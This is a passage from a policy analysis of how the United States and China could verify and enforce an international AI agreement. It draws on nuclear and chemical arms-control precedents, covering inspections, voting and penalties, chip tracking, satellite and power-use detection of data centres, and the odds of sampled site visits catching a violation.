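| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran and six powers | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (surveillance flights) | Over 30 states | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | 18.8 |
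| Antarctic Treaty | Dozens of states | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Dozens of states | 13.8 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored on average only 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other.

This is the best statistical support for starting with two countries, but it is fairly weak. The scores measure what treaties say, and a treaty with strict terms may still fail to detect violations. The Antarctic Treaty scores near the bottom even though it lets its leading members inspect any station at any time. The researchers chose the weights, and they gave less weight to the independence of inspectors, where an international agency should do best. A treaty with ten mechanisms also counts ten times in a tally of mechanisms, so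 a few long American-Soviet treaties can dominate the bilateral results. The data also exclude negotiations that collapsed.

The United States and China are not evenly matched in AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about eight months in model capabilities. The United States would therefore give up more under a limit on frontier AI, and Chinese inspectors would have more to learn from visits than American inspectors would. Equal rights of access would place a greater burden on the United States, unlike in arms control with the Soviet Union, where both sides were counting similar missiles.

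### The employees' letter and two answers to it

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It is good evidence that many of the people building these systems want the option of a slowdown, but it does not explain how one government would check another.

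IFP judged the letter's argument plausible but uncertain and made 23 recommendations, several of them on verification. It argues that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could require pausing it. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP therefore wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry that would fund prototypes, share test hardware and build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify.

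Its most original proposal is a cheating competition. National AI institutes or companies would each get a small computing cluster, drawing perhaps less than a megawatt, and make mock agreements with one another about how the clusters may be used. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The competition would produce a record of how often the checks fail against people who are trying to beat them, which the field badly needs.

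IFP also wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to draft common guidelines on automated AI research. The two countries would also discuss which verification technologies to use and whether they or a third party should do the auditing. American intelligence agencies would learn to monitor foreign computing without anyone's cooperation. But IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it says could raise the American compute advantage to well over a hundredfold. It expects a bigger lead to give the United States more leverage and more time. If Wan and colleagues are right about symmetry, a bigger lead could also make strict mutual inspection harder to negotiate, because China might see an offer of limits as an attempt to keep it in second place.

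The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), published a week after the letter, rejects waiting for technology and proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to offices and data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. AI systems would search the records for suspicious items, and inspectors would question the staff. Inspectors would look first at the jobs using the most compute and ask whether each was forbidden research. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with declared computing, then check satellite images and electricity use.

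Inspection is the most convincing method anyone has suggested for verifying a rule about how developers use AI in their own research. A power meter can't distinguish a model that helps a researcher from one that has replaced the researcher, but an inspector who reads the research team's messages and talks to its members probably could.

The obvious objection to Whole-Lab Inspection is secrecy, since an inspector with a login would get everything at once and legally, while theft is slow, patchy and risky for the thief. AI Frontiers argues that little would change, because staff already move between companies, spies can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can steal what is left. The commentary also compares its inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but the rules there took care to stop inspectors learning how the weapons worked, whereas Whole-Lab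 Inspection would give them the equivalent of the design files. The proposal therefore suits two governments that are already frightened enough to share most of what they know, and AI Frontiers expects it to need a political shock.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries start by sharing limited information about emerging threats and about methods for testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. This would need no inspectors and risk few secrets, but each country would have to take the other's word about the results.

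### A proposal with authors from both countries

Technical work on verification has often left out how the United States and China would check that each other's domestic enforcement was working. *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms published in July 2026, acknowledges that it does not cover this question.

On 24 November, twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe drew on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They begin by turning broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, since "Develop AI safely" is too vague to inspect. The hardware engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives examples of claims that are precise enough: that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones,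 or that training uses an agreed code and data set.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight includes inspectors reading records and interviewing staff. For proof, a data centre could repeat a sample of its recorded work to show that the results are the same, or use cryptography to confirm a fact about a computation without revealing the rest. Infrastructure-based verification can draw evidence from the chips, power supply and network links. The researchers call the approaches complementary. Repeating a job can confirm that a record is accurate but not that it is complete. A meter may reveal work missing from the record, and an inspector can ask the engineers what that work was for.

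The United States and China could also do research on verification that both would trust. Each has good reason to suspect a device built by the other, since a meter could secretly transmit data or fail to record certain computing jobs. To address a similar suspicion, the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests had the inspecting side bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose one for the measurement and kept the other to examine. Computer hardware is harder to check, because two chips can look alike and behave differently, but designing and testing the equipment jointly from the start would help. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification as a suitable subject for joint research.

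Chinese interest in checkable evidence extends beyond these authors. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong from Tsinghua University, argues that developers should not be the only ones holding safety records and that cryptography can prove claims to outsiders without exposing a model's weights or data.

From 1994 to 1999 American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged techniques for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but the programme ended amid American allegations that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. A joint project on AI verification would face the same danger, especially as its engineers would need to know how each country's data centres work. Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could happen, because some mechanisms are more developed than others and the arrangements still need research, testing and discussion with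 governments and industry.

### Two parties and everyone else

Two governments can begin verification faster than a hundred can. Inspections under the INF Treaty began seven months after it was signed, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from signature to come into force. But the INF negotiations had begun in 1981 and broke down for over a year, so the process moved quickly only once both leaders wanted a deal.

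Reciprocity also lets each side respond quickly to obstruction by refusing inspections the same day, but then neither side is being inspected. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the START treaties left problems to a commission of American and Russian officials who decided by consensus. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States then withheld data too, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An international agency can at least keep inspecting its other members when two of them are in a dispute.

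Countries outside the agreement may also host much of what needs inspecting. IFP reports that the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, rented through a cloud service. Visits to sites in China would have missed that training run. The INF Treaty offers a partial solution. In 1987, five West European countries hosting American missiles signed an agreement to admit Soviet inspectors, without becoming parties to the treaty. Thailand or the Gulf states could admit inspectors to data centres in the same way, though they would probably want something in return.

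An agreement between two countries also has a limited life if other countries keep developing AI. IFP estimates that training efficiency improves tenfold a year or more, while MIRI's draft assumes roughly threefold. The 100-day run on 10,000 chips in the opening section would need about 1,100 chips two years later at MIRI's rate, and only 100 at IFP's. By then many countries could manage it. The INF Treaty had a milder form of this problem. President Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Russian violations were a key reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), but Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the banned missiles.

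For other countries, a clean report from a rival is in one way better evidence than a clean report from a neutral agency, because the rival would gain from exposing a violation. This advantage disappears when both rivals benefit from silence. If American and Chinese developers each wanted to exceed a compute limit, their governments could quietly agree to overlook the violations, and no third country would have inspectors present.

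Accusations are even harder for outsiders to judge. The United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but kept most of its evidence secret, so for years its allies had little basis for judging the claim. In 2018 the Dutch government said that its own intelligence supported the accusation, and NATO backed the American finding soon afterwards. Few governments could independently check a Chinese or American training run in this way. The two powers could help by giving an outside body their declarations and inspection reports, with the secrets removed. They could also let its observers attend some visits, though the observers would see only what both governments had agreed to show them.

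## The case against an international inspectorate

All four designs assume that catching a violation matters. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have caught several violations, but critics of an AI inspectorate point out that little sometimes happened as a result.

### Who judges, and who can block a penalty

A board of 35 governments, not the IAEA's inspectors, decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The inspectors report to the director-general, who takes the evidence to the board. If most of those voting find the state in non-compliance, the board can withdraw the agency's technical help and report the breach to the UN Security Council. At the OPCW, the Executive Council looks at the evidence first, and the conference of all members can suspend a state's rights by a two-thirds vote. Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* explains that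 members can also take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

Only the Security Council can oblige every country to impose sanctions. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, even if the sanctions are against that member. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days to debate each veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it can't overturn one. If an AI agreement sent breaches to the Security Council, the Council could therefore never punish the United States or China against its will.

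These were the main votes on Iran and Syria:

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2006 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passed |
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | 9 | 3 | 3 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |
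| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Passed |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA board | Demand access and information from Iran | 21 | 3 | 10 | Passed |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

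### Iran: two referrals, twenty years apart

The first referral worked fairly well. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran, and inspectors then found that the country had hidden nuclear work for years. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

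The second attempt has gone badly. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites ever since. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of it remains at one site but can't verify this.

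The board took another 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. In June 2026 it demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Two weeks later the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, which had been at war since February. Iran said the inspectors could come only after a final deal, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

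When the IAEA's board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had condemned the board's decision. Eight days after the board's vote, the two countries vetoed the sanctions panel. The council still met in October to discuss the referral, since no member can veto a debate, but Russia denied that the meeting was legal, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

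The inspectors now know less about Iran's enrichment than they did before the finding. In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Israel would probably have attacked whatever the board decided, so the finding should not be blamed for the bombing, but it gave the board no peaceful way to make Iran comply.

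### Syria: seven and a half years to a suspension

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The Security Council unanimously decided to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but President Bashar al-Assad's government hid other weapons and kept using gas. In 2017, after a joint UN-OPCW team had blamed the government for several attacks, Russia and China vetoed sanctions. Later that year, Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate.

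The OPCW then set up its own team to identify attackers. In 2020 the team reported that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the team blamed the air force for dropping chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. Nine days later the conference suspended Syria, which lost only the right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. No member had been suspended before. Russia told the Security Council that the decision had broken the convention's norms and the practice of deciding by consensus, according to a United Nations record.

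Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were 100 more. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, the Syrian state news agency reported (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). In November the agency reported that the OPCW director-general had praised Syria's help in destroying the leftover weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

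### Russia: a lost seat

OPCW tests showed that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020 with a Novichok nerve agent. In April 2021, 58 members jointly condemned the attack. In 2024 the American government concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian soldiers, and it imposed sanctions, but Wasil noted late that year that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Ukraine asked for one in July 2025.

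OPCW members have penalized Russia mainly by keeping it off the Executive Council. They first voted it off in November 2023. Three years later, Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes, behind Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Russia remains a full member of the OPCW and votes in its conference.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained to the conference that a single political bloc now holds over a third of the council's seats, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a bloc of that size could block decisions of substance, which need a two-thirds majority.

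### What a finding is still worth

Defenders of inspection would say that inspectors establish facts and governments decide what to do about them. The IAEA's 2006 referral of Iran to the Security Council helped produce sanctions and then a deal because the major powers agreed on what they wanted. Governments can also act on a finding without the Security Council, as the United States and the European Union have often done by imposing their own sanctions. The OPCW's files on Assad's chemical weapons were still useful when a cooperative government took over.

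Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, discusses the limits of inspection in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He observes that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran. He still favours an AI agency because governments agree on some goals, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons, and an audit could reassure each government that the others were taking basic precautions. Wasil adds that an AI agreement need not be permanent, since its purpose would be to allow time for research on controlling advanced AI.

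That reply is reasonable, but AI would leave governments much less time to act. Syria was suspended 38 months after the Saraqib attack. If the compute needed to build a given model falls by two-thirds a year, as MIRI's draft assumes, a model that needed 10,000 chips at the time of a violation would need about 300 after 38 months. It would need about 2,500 after 15 months, the time between the Iranian finding and the referral. By then other countries could probably build the model too, and a penalty would do little to contain it.

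### A technology too easy to spread

In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely, because verifying a comprehensive ban would be technically almost impossible. He said that governments and companies may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has many users, that much of it has both civilian and military uses, and that developers can build it into many other systems. On this view, AI is far more like ordinary software or electronics than like plutonium, and no one has ever tried to inspect software worldwide.

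Kozyulin is right about finished models, because no inspectorate could track what each person does with a model once thousands have downloaded its weights. But a treaty does not have to cover every use of AI, and the largest training runs need hardware that very few companies can make. Brundage thinks the chip supply chain would be easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

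Brundage is less confident about what he calls the "last mile". He suggests that inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. They might also miss a company switching off a safety feature because it slowed down automated research. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to leave time for diplomacy if it cheated. Brundage writes that in AI some critical change might take hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might also take months. Nobody knows yet how much warning there would be, and a regime that could slow a months-long training run might be useless against a sudden change to an existing model.

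### Too much power, or too many leaks

Some proposals would give an international body powers well beyond inspection. Wasil describes an "Island model" put forward by Ian Hogarth, then chair of Britain's AI safety institute, in which a joint international laboratory would do research on superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Other laboratories would have to stop such work, and inspectors would make sure they did. Whoever controlled the joint laboratory could then have the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor able to resist its misuse. A body that only approved training runs would have less power, but it could still delay one developer's run for six months, citing safety, while approving a rival's with little scrutiny.

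Past inspectorates have rarely abused their power in this way. The usual complaint about the IAEA and the OPCW is that powerful states ignore them. This record is only partly reassuring, because neither body controlled a technology that could do a government's work. It would be safer to divide the powers. Inspectors would examine sites and report, a separate body of governments would judge their findings, and national authorities would carry out any penalty. The joint laboratory should stay out of this arrangement, because an inspectorate in the same organisation would have a reason to suppress the laboratory's competitors.

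The fear of leaks has more precedent. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping during the 1990s. This badly damaged the inspectors' claim to be neutral. Iran now gives a similar reason for keeping the IAEA out. In November it told member states that, because the United States sits on the IAEA's board, it had no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections would not guide further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but any state whose sites had been bombed might make it sincerely.

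An AI inspectorate could share only its conclusions with its governing board and keep the raw data to itself, and it could use tests that reveal less about a model. Governments would then have to trust conclusions they could not check, and some would refuse to.

### Duties without authority

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later the five still have thousands of warheads. India refused to join a treaty it considered discriminatory, and tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on trade with states outside the treaty. Other governments could reasonably conclude that India benefited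 from staying out.

Critics expect an AI treaty to repeat this bargain. A country with no frontier developer would have to pass new laws, register its chips and admit inspectors, while the countries that already own most of the computing power decided what counted as a violation. Its influence might be limited to speaking at the annual conference and filing complaints. MIRI's draft comes close to this, since it would subject a university with more than 16 H100s to rules that two governments could change between them.

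How unfair the treaty would be depends heavily on where it sets the threshold. If the rules covered only the largest training runs, a country with no such runs would have almost nothing to declare, and most inspections would be in the United States and China. The burden would then fall mainly on the strongest states, the opposite of what happens under the nuclear treaty. The chemical convention is also a better precedent than the nuclear treaty because its ban applies equally to all members.

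Leaving an AI agreement might also bring less security than leaving a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons can protect the country that owns them, but an AI system that escapes human control would endanger its own country as well as others. This argument won't persuade a government that mainly wants economic or military advantage from AI. To keep such governments in, a treaty would have to offer something they could not easily get outside it, such as access to chips. Elected seats on the governing body and the right to see the evidence behind a finding and contest it would help address the complaint about authority.

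### Three inspections or seven

The most basic obstacle is that a government that thinks it is winning a race has little reason to accept limits. If it refuses, the quality of the inspectors makes no difference. President Trump's rejection of global rules in September is a recent example, and Kozyulin also counts the Pentagon's position as a substantial factor.

Daley (2026) examines this through the 1963 test-ban talks in *Proving the Negative*, an essay published by War on the Rocks in August. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests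 legal.

Daley argues that the figures of three and seven visits, neither of which came from a seismologist, each expressed a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Suppose that 20 tremors a year remain suspicious after all other evidence has been considered, and that one of them is a secret test. Three visits chosen at random would have a 15 per cent chance of including the test, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. Even seven visits would miss it about two times in three, and each extra visit gives the other side another opportunity to spy.

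For AI, Daley imagines an agreement much like the notice rule. The United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold, let a joint secretariat compare chip records with inventories, and agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Both could continue developing AI, but each would be warned of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. But he argues that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists, and a leader that expects its lead to become permanent has no incentive to join, because the warnings would only help its rival catch up.

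Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis of chip records, for example, would catch more cheating, but it would also let the other side infer more about how a laboratory trains its models. If the parties strip detail from the records to prevent this, they leave more doubt about compliance, and politicians who oppose the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. A new monitoring device might therefore make it harder to win domestic support for an agreement, even if the device worked perfectly.

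Daley's essay is more a warning about design than proof that an agreement is impossible. He assumes, without arguing for it, that both governments see some benefit in early warning. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September suggests that they do, though sharing news of an accident is a much smaller concession than letting in a rival's inspectors.

### Making a finding count

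Weak enforcement has three obvious remedies: automatic consequences, different voting rules, and responses that grow with the evidence.

The 2015 Iran deal contained the best-known automatic penalty, called snapback. Any party to the deal could complain to the Security Council of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China objected but could not stop it, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

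Restoring the sanctions did not ensure their enforcement. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported that the two countries were still resisting the committee's revival a year later. They also vetoed the new mandate that the expert panel needed. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that Russia considered the matter closed because the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would also have to make the funding and staffing for their enforcement automatic.

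Voting rules can also make a penalty the default. The OPCW carries out a challenge inspection unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and a treaty could apply the same rule to penalties. The World Trade Organization went further in 1995 by making rulings in trade disputes take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing country has been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court without enough judges to hear the case.

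The drafters would also need to say whether abstentions count. The OPCW ignores them, so Syria's suspension passed the two-thirds threshold with 87 votes to 15, or 85 per cent. If the 34 abstentions had counted, support would have been 64 per cent and the motion would have narrowly failed.

Automatic penalties would be dangerous if ambiguous evidence could trigger them. If inspectors monitor 80 data centres, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, they should expect four false alarms annually. A treaty that cut off chips after every alarm would soon lose its members. It could instead begin with mild steps and set a deadline for each, perhaps like this:

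| What inspectors find | What follows without a vote |
|---|---|
| A site's power use does not match its records | The operator has two days to explain, and inspectors make an extra visit |
| The explanation fails, or the state refuses the visit | Other parties hold back chip deliveries to that state |
| Inspectors confirm an undeclared training run above the threshold | The run must stop, and other parties may suspend their own limits until it does |

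The IAEA board also moved from a finding to a demand and then a referral over Iran, but each step was delayed by the need for a new vote. Fixed deadlines would remove most of that delay. Someone would still have to decide whether a state's explanation was inadequate, and the state would dispute the decision, so the treaty would need a quick appeal to technical experts from uninvolved countries.

Withholding chips would hurt most countries badly. It would hurt China less, because China is building its own supply chain, and it could hardly work against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. If either of these two cheated, the only penalty nobody could block would be for the other to abandon its own limits. That threat can deter cheating only while both countries prefer the limits to a race, and carrying it out would restart the race.

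## Whether inspectors could find a hidden violation

A violation can be penalised only if someone detects it. Inspectors would need different methods for finding secret data centres and for finding secret work at declared ones.

Researchers differ over how good those methods could become. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that governments could do so after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made some pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. MIRI's survey of the field, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is also hopeful if governments have enough political will, but warns that most of the methods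 need years of research first. *How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic about finding chips that inspectors don't already know about. It concludes that this would get harder and harder, although inspectors could probably keep control of the chips they do know about.

### Following chips from the factory

MIRI's survey recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. New chips come from a few factories, whereas a hidden data centre could be almost anywhere, and several small ones could work together on one model. As in MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory until it is destroyed.

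If tracking worked perfectly from the first day of an agreement, a hidden data centre could contain only chips made before that day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to their owners, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* guesses that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Inspectors with access to sales records should be able to identify more owners than researchers using public information, but they would also need to find out which building each chip is in, which is harder.

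American export controls give some idea of how chip tracking fails in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips had been detected.

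One case behind this estimate involved an on-site count. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The gap may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Still, comparing import records with a physical count revealed a discrepancy that needed explaining.

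These figures are a poor guide to how many chips would go missing under a treaty. Nobody now registers exported chips and then checks on them every few months, as MIRI's draft agreement would require, so the number should be much lower. But most of the known smugglers were traders and front companies, and a government would have better means of hiding its activity.

Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites almost immediately, since they need only access, a register and cameras. The main weakness of these counts is that inspectors can be deceived. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance and showed the inspectors substitute equipment with copied serial numbers. Inspectors can reduce this risk by waiting until the last moment to choose which site and chips to check, and by using identifying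 marks that are hard to copy.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location by having several servers at known positions exchange signed messages with it and time its replies. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of that server. An operator can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. However, the chip signs its messages with a secret key, and MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

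### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites need no permission from the country they photograph. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* works out how this evidence fades as a facility shrinks:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
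| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is the main evidence for the common view that satellites can detect data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips. But four sites are very few, and a program that found half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its figure rests on one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more than they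 admit.

The test also used data centres that nobody was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents by disguising the building, though it considers the larger one difficult to conceal.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres that satellites miss. Most buildings use much less power at night, while an AI data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A flat load of 10 MW is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a load of 0.1 MW does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Utilities already collect these records, but inspectors can obtain them only if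 the host country cooperates, and a suspect government might alter them.

Neither method needs to be conclusive, because hiding a site from one can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss, but only a few companies know how to build one, and their staff might talk. Scher and colleagues propose adding sting operations, in which officials pose as dealers to catch people buying unregistered chips. Such methods depend on intelligence services, which is one reason Baker and colleagues doubt that an international agency could do this work alone. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national governments.

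### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can't be everywhere, but they can choose where to go at random. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and has lied about 10 of them. Inspectors visit 40, and always recognise a false declaration when they see one. The chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where N is the number of declared sites, K the number with false declarations, n the number visited, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here that is 1 − C(190, 40) ÷ C(200, 40). The second term works out as 160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191, or about 0.10, so inspectors who visit a fifth of the sites have a 90 per cent chance of catching the country.

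The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of false declarations. If the country has lied about two sites, inspectors making the same 40 visits would catch it 36 per cent of the time, and if it has lied about one, only 20 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single false site, they would have to visit 180 of the 200. A government planning one secret training run would need only one site, or a few.

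Inspectors may also visit the right site and miss the violation. If they recognise a false declaration only half the time, the 90 per cent chance of detection in the first example falls to 66 per cent. Repeated visits help if the violation lasts, as it would with missing chips. Inspectors who visited a new random selection of 40 sites each quarter, and recognised every false declaration at those sites, would have a 59 per cent chance of finding a single false declaration within a year.

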